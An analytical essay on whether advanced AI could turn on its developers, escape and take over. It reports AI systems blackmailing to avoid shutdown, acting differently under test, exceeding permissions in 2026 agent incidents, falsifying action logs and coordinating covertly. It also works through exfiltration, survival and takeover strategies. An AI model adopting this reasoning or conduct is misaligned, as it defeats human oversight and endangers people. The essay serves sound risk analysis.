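In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random, but still finds only three general tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to have more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, since each has drawbacks that may outweigh its benefits. For example, an AI that only wanted to bring someone milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to acquire power. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) disputes the tendency to keep present desires, arguing that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

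*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original argument. It treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals will tend to prefer it. But many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an AI can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An AI that only wants to avoid one particular outcome would choose the first option, while an AI that only wants to achieve one would choose the second.

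Unlike more limited power, near-total control would let an AI bring about almost anything it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument predicts more about an AI with a good chance of ruling the world than about one surrounded by strong rivals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also replies to Gallow. It derives an AI's incentive from its need to persist, without assuming that its goals are random, but describes the result as "an incentive, not a prediction".

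These replies leave a good reason to worry about very capable AI, but they don't show that it would turn on its developers. That depends on which goals training produces and how strongly the AI holds them.

### Why good intentions might not show

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that AIs with very different goals would still try to survive and acquire resources. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect a benevolent young AI and a paperclip maximiser to act almost alike at first. If this is right, developers could not easily tell the two apart.

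*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* explains who an AI would have to overcome. Its owners come first, because they could switch it off or start a second copy with different goals. It would also have to deal with governments, other research teams and any AIs those teams had built. Even an AI that wanted to protect people would need enough power to defend all of them against rival systems.

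This reasoning applies to an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth or require it to exist for a long time, and which cares about results but not how it gets them. A benevolent AI that valued honesty, or wanted people to be able to correct its mistakes, might let its owners switch it off. The danger that good and bad AIs would behave alike therefore comes from building systems that pursue very large goals by any means, and developers could try to build a different kind.

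### The treacherous turn

An AI could turn against its developers without changing its goals. Suppose its goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. While it is weak, cooperating may be the best way to do that, because people give useful systems more computers. Bostrom argues that if it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once.

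Suppose cooperating with its developers would give an AI 30% of what it could achieve by ruling the world, while a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. If it cared only about the expected result, it would rebel only if its chance of success was above 30%. Even then, it might wait, since its chances could still be improving. Plans to retrain or replace it would be a reason to act sooner.

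Good behaviour by a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI which works with its owners doesn't have to spend resources on hiding or fighting, so it may advance faster than one that rebels early. It could cooperate until it was superintelligent and had a large infrastructure, and so skip the period in which people could still defeat it.

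Developers can discourage rebellion by improving security, which makes it less likely to succeed, and by giving the AI some of what it wants, which makes cooperation more attractive. Neither method works well on an AI that is almost certain to succeed and wants everything.

### Which comes first, bad goals or concealment?

If an AI acquired dangerous goals before it learned to hide them, developers would have a short warning period in which they could protect themselves. Turchin credits this idea to Goertzel in his 2015 post *A Map*.

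Turchin argues that a goal can be harmless on a small scale and deadly on a large one. A thousand paperclips are useful, a trillion are useless, and 10³⁰ would threaten humanity's existence. If each weighed a gram, 10³⁰ paperclips would have about 170 times the mass of the Earth. An AI that wanted as many as possible would look like a good factory manager while it controlled one factory. Because it would have nothing to hide, developers could not discover the problem by catching it in a lie.

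This weakens Goertzel's argument but doesn't refute it. Developers could ask the AI what it would do with much more power, or give it that power in a simulation. A young AI might answer frankly if it didn't yet understand that its answer could get it switched off. These tests would become less useful once the AI could recognise them and work out which answer its developers wanted.

Developers could also respond to a warning sign in a way that hides later ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power-seeking often produces results that training rewards. If developers punish only the cases they notice, they may teach an AI to seek power secretly.

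### Deception in tests

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 models from several companies in fictional office settings. In one experiment, a model managing a company's email read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so this figure doesn't indicate how often a model would do the same in an ordinary office.

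Anthropic also asked Claude to consider whether the situation was a test. Claude attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Someone who saw only the runs that Claude called tests would have thought the model much safer than it was in the runs it called real.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to reduce it. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that, across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

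Those are large improvements, but the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Apollo and OpenAI found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so it may explain part of the improvement. In one experimental run, test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Counting written remarks could understate the true rate, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Test awareness makes good results harder to trust, but it isn't evidence of bad intentions, since a capable model might notice that a situation looks artificial.

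Testing can still reveal problems. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is roughly the kind of warning Goertzel had in mind, and the company acted on it. A system can also exceed its permissions by trying too hard to finish a task, so the test results don't establish that the model had bad goals.

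### Reasons for optimism

Language models understand people's wishes much better than the simple programs in many older examples. Thorstad discusses a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and explained why that would be wrong.

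This is good evidence that an AI need not interpret its instructions so literally that it causes disaster. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because describing the right action is easier than choosing it under pressure. Some models in the blackmail experiment acknowledged that their plan was unethical before carrying it out.

AI may also help solve the problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research. If the feedback loop that makes AI more capable also speeds up this research, safety could keep up. Progress would be most reliable where people can check a result without trusting the system that produced it. An AI with a hidden aim would have a reason to do the research badly, and subtle mistakes may be hard to spot.

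### A habit or a lasting aim?

A model might deceive people because it has learned a habit, such as saying whatever earned a high score in training, or because deception serves a lasting aim. A single lie looks the same in either case. More training may remove a habit, but it could teach an AI with a hidden aim to behave well only when people are watching.

Researchers can test whether an AI has a lasting aim by changing the details of a situation while keeping the stakes the same. A lasting aim should survive such changes, whereas a habit may disappear when the language or the story changes, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's willingness to launch nuclear weapons did when Touchent switched from English to Japanese. An AI with a lasting aim should also try another method when people block its first, and accept a worse score on its task if that advances the aim.

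The blackmail results are ambiguous by this standard. Claude behaved worse when it said the situation was real, as a model with a hidden aim would. But so would a model that had learned to be especially careful in tests, or one playing the role the story seemed to suggest. It would be more worrying if copies of a model doing unrelated tasks, with no way to communicate, kept working towards the same unauthorised result.

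Behavioural tests may fail to reveal the aims of an AI that can recognise every test. Researchers would then need to look for those aims in its internal workings, which Thorstad notes are still difficult to interpret. A habit in a powerful enough system could also kill people, but it would tend to appear whenever its usual cue did. A treacherous turn, by contrast, requires an aim that lasts while the AI waits for its chance.

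## Could an AI escape from its developers?

After a treacherous turn, an AI would still be running on its developers' computers, with whatever access they had given it. Turchin and Denkenberger call an AI at this stage "jailed", and "hidden" once it has reached the internet but is still weak enough for people to shut down.

### Arguments about the box

Early writers on AI risk called confinement "AI boxing". Developers would keep a powerful AI on an isolated computer and let it communicate only through a narrow channel, such as short written answers. Turchin and Denkenberger see little danger from an AI confined this way, except through the advice it gives.

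*Summa Technologiae*, a 1960s book by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, gives an example in which people ask an advisory machine to stop population growth. It recommends a type of toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate two genes that are dangerous in combination. The machine searched for the best way to do what people asked, without any aim of harming anyone.

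Someone who checked each recommendation separately would approve both. A narrow channel limits how much an AI can tell people, but not the effects of following its advice. Lem's example depends on a reckless request, so more careful questions would have prevented this particular disaster.

An AI that was trying to escape could give advice that would help it do so. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might falsely predict a catastrophe and offer to prevent it, or start a nuclear war so that its operators would release it to help them win. The first scenario is more plausible, because an AI that could start a war from inside its box would already have much of the influence the box was meant to prevent.

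Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could escape through conversation alone. In 2002 he played a confined AI in text conversations with two volunteers, who played the guard and were confident that they would not release it. Both let him out. He never published the conversations, and he lost two of three later games. The results show that a clever person can sometimes persuade a guard, but we can't estimate how often an AI would succeed from five games with the same player. The AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks by using software themselves, often don't have to persuade anyone, because developers connect them to shared tools and sometimes to the internet.

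### Overstepping, copying and surviving

An AI oversteps when it acts outside the limits its developers set, for example by entering a computer it has no permission to use. It copies itself when it moves its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, to a machine its developers don't control. It survives if the copy keeps running there without the developers.

News reports of an AI "escaping" usually describe an AI that exceeded its permissions. An agent can break into a distant computer while its model still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can end the attack by switching the model off. That would not stop a copy that survived elsewhere, which is what an AI would need to stay hidden.

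### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, without internet access.

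According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began during training. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a system failure in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' improvised message board. The agents built another on 8 July, when testing resumed, and had got into Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. In response to a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests.

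METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the week of the attack. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task that required exploiting a flaw that could not be exploited.

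The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said they wanted to steal answers, but METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

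The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent falsified part of the record of its actions, though only on a small scale. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI describes another agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after a different agent sent it a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline.

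METR's investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

The intruders ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and began to monitor the reasoning of its most capable models more widely. It says its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but this test favours the system because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several signals at the time.

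### Incidents at other organisations

The break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude entered the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

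Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

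The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to faulty test setups than to the models' aims. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and in late July it was discussing an outside review with METR. The newer models behaved better, which is encouraging, but the three results came from different scenarios, so they can't establish that newer models are safer.

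The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access and without their usual filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

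That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. It also left public messages and accounts for other agents, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm and shut everything down within about an hour of raising the alarm, but says that some attempts came close to succeeding. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but in others it overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed.

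On 23 October Anthropic published more about this case. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even after Anthropic told it that the developers were real people. This makes the behaviour harder to explain as a simple misunderstanding.

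Google and Meta have acknowledged incidents too. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* attributes both to badly configured tests that were connected to the internet. Meta's model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, changed another company's internal systems. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them.

Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* reports that OpenAI's agents read public data on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It also found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives in May and June, which it could not confidently trace to the company. In a milder case,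 Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the site marked as spam.

### How close were these agents to a jailed AI?

The agents repeatedly went beyond their limits, sometimes for days, and several organisations failed to notice. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. People can therefore no longer assume that an AI will stay confined just because they have switched off its internet access and told it so.

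But a confined AI would be trying to escape, whereas the agents of 2026 were trying to pass tests. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the agents at AISI did not try to break out of the machines they ran on.

OpenAI's agents are a less clear case. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and gain access that might be useful to the group. These were instrumental goals, but the agents pursued them only to improve a test score. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training. Training had rewarded some of the probing, so a trained habit of cheating could explain most of what the agents did.

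The incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents would overstep in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack the company's infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about released products but less so about research, where developers remove safeguards to find out what a new model can do. They therefore need confinement to be most reliable at the stage when they know the least about the model.

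### Has an AI copied itself?

None of these incidents involved a model moving its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic says that Claude did not do so. OpenAI's agents came closer to being able to, since they gained control of a research cluster, but OpenAI reports no theft of a model.

The evidence on whether an AI could copy itself to other computers comes from tests. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covers four steps: getting money and computers, taking the model's weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, or nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers and take weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity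 checks and keep copies running reliably. AISI concluded that none of the models was a credible threat. It later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Those models are far weaker than the ones that caused the incidents of 2026, so their failures are now weak evidence that newer models would fail. The tests were also simplified, and passing each part separately is easier than completing the whole process against a company's real defences.

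A large model takes time to copy, which can help its developers catch an escape. Sending out a terabyte of weights at 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, would take about 22 hours. At 10 gigabits a second it would take less than 15 minutes. A company that capped outgoing data at the slower rate could have most of a day to notice the transfer, provided someone was monitoring it.

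### Could a copy survive?

A stolen copy would need somewhere to run. If a large model required eight advanced chips, and each cost $3 an hour to rent, one copy would cost about $210,000 a year. An AI that could do skilled work might earn or steal this money, but it would have to avoid attracting attention. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 failed to get a much smaller sum. While setting up the account it used in Anthropic's tests, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed and it managed without one.

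An escaped AI would find it much harder to improve itself than to pay rent on its chips, since with a few dozen of them it could run far fewer experiments than companies that own vast data centres. If the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every four months, a copy that didn't improve for a year would face systems that could handle tasks eight times as long. A hidden AI therefore can't count on its chances getting better with time unless it finds a way to get far more computing power.

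People would also hunt for an escaped AI, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to use every available means, including shutting down the internet, cutting off electricity around the world and even nuclear strikes. Those measures would hurt people so badly that governments would probably hesitate, especially if they weren't sure that a dangerous copy existed. The AI's owners could instead send a second copy to find it, but OpenAI's agents were easily drawn into one another's plans, so a copy with the same training might join the one that escaped.

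Other companies' systems would also be a threat. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams would build such an AI within two years of each other. If they finished at evenly spaced times, a new rival would appear about once a week.

Secrecy may be the easiest of these problems, judging by the summer's events. Almost ten weeks passed between the first note on the agents' message board and the alert that exposed them, and those agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. A copy on rented machines would be surrounded by fewer staff who knew what normal activity looked like. But while it remained weak, it would still have to earn money, use scarce chips and avoid every mistake that might give it away.

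### An AI that stays

An AI that stays with its owners avoids all these difficulties, because they already provide its chips, pay its bills and defend it from outsiders. Turchin and Denkenberger see this as the advantage of cooperating with them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also describes two ways people expect to lose control without the AI escaping. In one, an AI seems cooperative until it suddenly seizes power. In the other, people gradually hand over control as AI replaces them in one role after another.

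Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, describes a middle course in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She imagines a group of agents secretly running on a developer's own computers and weakening the systems that might detect them. The company keeps buying chips and training better models, which the group recruits. As the staff hand over more of their work, the agents come to control the company and the design of its future AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same systems.

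Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to take the first step, establishing a lasting hidden presence inside a company, within about six months of August 2026. She also writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. This is a personal impression, and there is no scale to check it against. Going from cheating on a test to secretly running a company would require patience and a lasting aim, and few of the agents showed any patience.

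The attack does support parts of her scenario. Agents gained control of OpenAI's machines and tried to alter the records that investigators would rely on. They also continued a project after the agent that started it was gone. METR reports that the founder of the message board handed its research to a new agent with the same task, and that this agent then directed hundreds of others. The messages preserved the project's aim, so no single agent had to keep it for long.

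Some readers of her post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the tests on computers with no outside connection. That would be sensible for a hacking test, but it would not work for agents that write the company's software and run its experiments, because they need access to the systems that a hidden group would use. Developers would have to check how these agents use their access, using records that the agents cannot change. An AI that did its job well and waited would leave very little for them to find, because its owners would have approved everything it had done.

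## Would humanity survive an AI's bid for power?

An AI that had escaped, or had secretly gained control of the company that built it, would still not rule the world. Governments would have armies, rival companies would have their own AIs, and people would run the power stations. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI in this position would have more reason to be violent than a stronger one. They expect it to choose "simpler and more brutal" methods because it would be short of both power and time.

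In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI far above human level that could build its own microscopic machines could probably take over the world without a single death. A much weaker AI would lose. The most violent case is an AI between the two, strong enough to try to take over but not strong enough to win easily.

### Reasons to kill early

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI would have reason to kill everyone during its rise, because people could switch it off or build a second AI. They add that an AI that understood people poorly might kill them to make the world easier to predict.

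An AI that feared shutdown or rivals would have a reason to kill some people, but a weaker reason to kill everyone. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, so an AI that wanted to stop rival projects could leave the other 8 billion alone. It could also sabotage those projects without killing anybody. Turchin and Denkenberger mention erasing hard drives, slipping errors into code and frightening researchers with late-night phone calls. Wanting a more predictable world is an even weaker reason to kill everyone, because war makes the world harder to predict.

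Killing everyone wouldn't be simple either. A young AI might manage to provoke a nuclear war or release a fairly basic pathogen, but some people would probably survive, and they might work out what had attacked them.

An AI could instead threaten to kill everyone. During the cold war the American strategist Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine, a weapon that would destroy the world if an enemy took some forbidden step. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a young AI might build one and demand power in return for not using it. Even an AI that wanted to help people might do this. If it judged actions purely by their expected results, it would make a threat that had a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of ending in extinction, provided it thought its victory would do more than 99 times as much good as extinction would do harm.

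The AI might have to kill many people before anyone believed its threats. But governments would give in only if they also believed that it would spare them afterwards, and mass murder would make that promise less convincing.

### An AI that still needs people

An AI that killed everyone early might also destroy itself, because it would depend on people to run the power stations, repair the grid and make its chips. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that causing a global catastrophe would help a young AI only if it had its own source of energy and a safe location.

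Solar panels and a stock of spare parts might keep a small AI running for a while. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have about a third left after ten years. It would also struggle to build the machines it needed to improve itself or search for human survivors, so the survivors might well outlast it.

This is a strong reason not to kill everyone early, but an AI might ignore it. A young AI could misjudge how much it needed people. Or it could be sure that its owners would delete it tomorrow, in which case an attack that gave it a 5% chance of survival would look better than doing nothing. An AI that a doomsday cult built to kill people might not care whether it outlived them.

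An AI could also need human labour without needing every human. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might enslave a small workforce, perhaps with a virus that infected people's brains, until machines could take over. Everyone else would be expendable. That would be horrifying, but it would not be extinction while the workers lived. A single large chip maker employs tens of thousands of people, more than enough to continue the species if the AI let them have children.

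### Two stories of takeover

An AI that understood that it depended on people would have a reason to wait. In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, an AI waits nearly three years.

In the ending where the race continues, an American company finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese project is only two months behind, so the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it makes itself useful to officials until they follow almost all of its advice.

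In the scenario AI 2027, an American AI called Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and a Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where well-paid workers build factories by following instructions the AIs send to their phones and smart glasses. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which one new system replaces them both. The new system serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve their countries. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases and uses drones to kill the survivors.

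Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a more violent story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, works in secret and releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Enough people survive to keep industry going, and they hand more computers and more of their work to AI while they look for treatments. Both AIs keep people alive while people are useful to them. People give up power in the book because of a disaster the AI caused, rather than because everything seems to be going well, as in AI 2027.

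Yudkowsky and Soares stress in the book's online notes, *Resources for Part II*, that their story isn't a prediction. Any detailed story is unlikely to come true. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. But an AI that failed at one step might try something else. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that even if governments locked down the internet and the laboratories that make DNA, the AI could start a cult or buy robots to build a secret laboratory. It is plausible that an AI far more intelligent than people could keep finding other ways, but this is less convincing for a young AI, which might get only one chance before people found it.

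Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, criticises the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) for giving advanced AI to only one side. If people had strong AI too, he argues, the biological attack would be far from certain to kill everyone. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In a discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending people never learn how to make AI loyal. Buterin's defence would therefore work only if people had already solved at least part of the alignment problem.

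### How soon could robots replace people?

Factories around the world install roughly half a million industrial robots a year. Most are arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place, and people install and repair them. In AI 2027, the special zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, more than 20 times the current rate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully automated robot economy would double about once a year at that stage, whereas today's economy takes about 20 years. They point out that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that countries switched whole industries to making weapons in the Second World War. The comparison with cars favours a fast estimate, because cars are easier to make than the machines that make them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics also expect regulations and factory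 construction times to slow growth.

If production started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, it would add about 32 million robots in 18 months, far fewer than the world's more than 3 billion workers. But an AI would need to replace only the people who kept its own power stations, chip plants and factories running, so it could do without humanity long before robots could do every human job.

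### Finding helpers

Until then, an AI would need people to work for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, tested how persuasive AI is. Participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

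AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. After many of the debaters practised against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It normally made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but about 12 under these limits. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

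Giving away a few pence is very different from betraying an employer or building a weapon. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

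An AI wouldn't need to persuade the average person, though. If one person in 100,000 would help it do something seriously harmful, an AI that spoke to 10 million people would find 100 helpers. But the other 9,999,900 would refuse, and some of them would report it. An AI that needs to stay hidden therefore can't recruit openly on a large scale.

An AI would be safer hiring people who didn't know what they were working towards. The workers in AI 2027 think they are being paid well to build ordinary factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still make sense if its AI, Agent-5, were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The experiments suggest that current AI may already be persuasive enough for much of this work, at least in writing.

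### How long could it afford to wait?

Waiting is risky if a rival might appear. If *n* teams finish at random times over a period *T*, the average gap between one team and the next is *T*/(*n* + 1). Turchin and Denkenberger guess 100 teams over two years, which gives a gap of about a week, but fewer teams would leave the leader much more time.

| Teams finishing over two years | Average gap | Chance that the second team finishes within a month of the first |
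|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 months | 19% |
| 20 | About 5 weeks | 57% |
| 100 | About 7 days | 99% |

Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a week would be long enough to gain a decisive advantage, because an AI has to test each new version of itself. Five teams is closer to the number of companies now competing for the lead. With five, the leader would usually be a few months ahead, but there would still be about a one in five chance that a rival was less than a month behind. The real gap might be shorter, since a team that learned it was behind could switch on its own system before the system was ready.

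The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of the gaps between leading AI models today. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the typical model held it for about seven weeks. A company's lead may last longer, because a company can overtake its own model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier count put the gap at three months.

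These figures are closer to the five-team estimate than to the 100-team one. They also suggest that attacking a few leading companies wouldn't gain an AI much time. Within about four months, people all over the world might be able to download a system as capable as the one that launched the attack.

But the figures come from a period when everyone was improving at roughly similar speeds. If the leader alone began to progress much faster, even a seven-week lead could become decisive, and the leader's AI could outgrow its rivals instead of attacking them. A young AI would have more reason to hurry in a slow take-off, when its rivals could keep up.

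### War between AIs

If several AIs reached this level together, they might fight over who would rule, but war is usually a bad deal for both sides. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of everything they want. Each can expect half of the remaining four-fifths, or 40%, so both would do better by splitting everything equally. This is a good reason to expect very capable AIs to bargain. They might even merge, as in AI 2027, by designing a joint successor that gradually replaces them both while each inspects the other.

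Bargaining can fail if both AIs are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from a war, and no division can give both that much. Bargaining can also fail if power is shifting. An AI that has an even chance of winning today but expects to be much weaker next month may prefer to fight now, because its rival could break any promise later.

AIs might try to build trust by showing each other their source code, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the code could be fake. Even two AIs that wanted to help people might therefore arm themselves against each other. A truce could also collapse too quickly for people to intervene. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes, partly because of automated trading.

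People could die in such a war as bystanders. The AIs would run on computers in places where people live, and if they hid copies of themselves in many locations, neither could attack the other precisely. Damage could also spread to neutral countries, as the smoke from a nuclear war would. An AI with its own robots and power supply would not need clean air or food, so it would lack one reason human leaders have to avoid weapons that would poison the whole planet.

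Humans could also die as hostages. If one AI cared about people and its rival didn't, the rival could threaten to release a deadly virus unless the first AI surrendered. The first AI might discourage such threats by refusing ever to give in, but then it would have to accept the deaths if its rival carried out a threat.

A bargain between AIs would prevent the war but wouldn't necessarily protect people. In AI 2027, two AIs agree to share the world, and then their joint successor kills almost everyone.

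### When every AI obeys its owner

Critch thinks many interacting AIs could be dangerous even after developers had learned to make each one safe. He has put the chance of extinction from such interactions at about 50%, and thinks the danger would come some years after the first individually safe systems. Each AI might faithfully help a company or country compete, while the competition as a whole ruined something everyone needed, such as the atmosphere.

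Turchin and Denkenberger give a military example in which one country's AI has orders to kill everyone in an enemy group, and the enemy's AI has orders to kill everyone outside that group. Both AIs do what their owners want, but together they are trying to kill all humans.

People could ask their AIs to negotiate a way out. The AIs would have to be good at bargaining, and their owners would have to accept terms that made them give up an advantage. Critch himself suggests worldwide limits on computing power that would let people use AI, but not enough of it to destroy civilisation, though he calls this a guess and not an optimistic one.

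Critch's 50% is a personal judgement, and it is hard to check because nobody has seen a world run by many safe and very powerful AIs. The number is less sound than the point behind it, which is that making an AI obey its owner doesn't stop owners from wanting things that are dangerous in combination.

### What would improve the odds?

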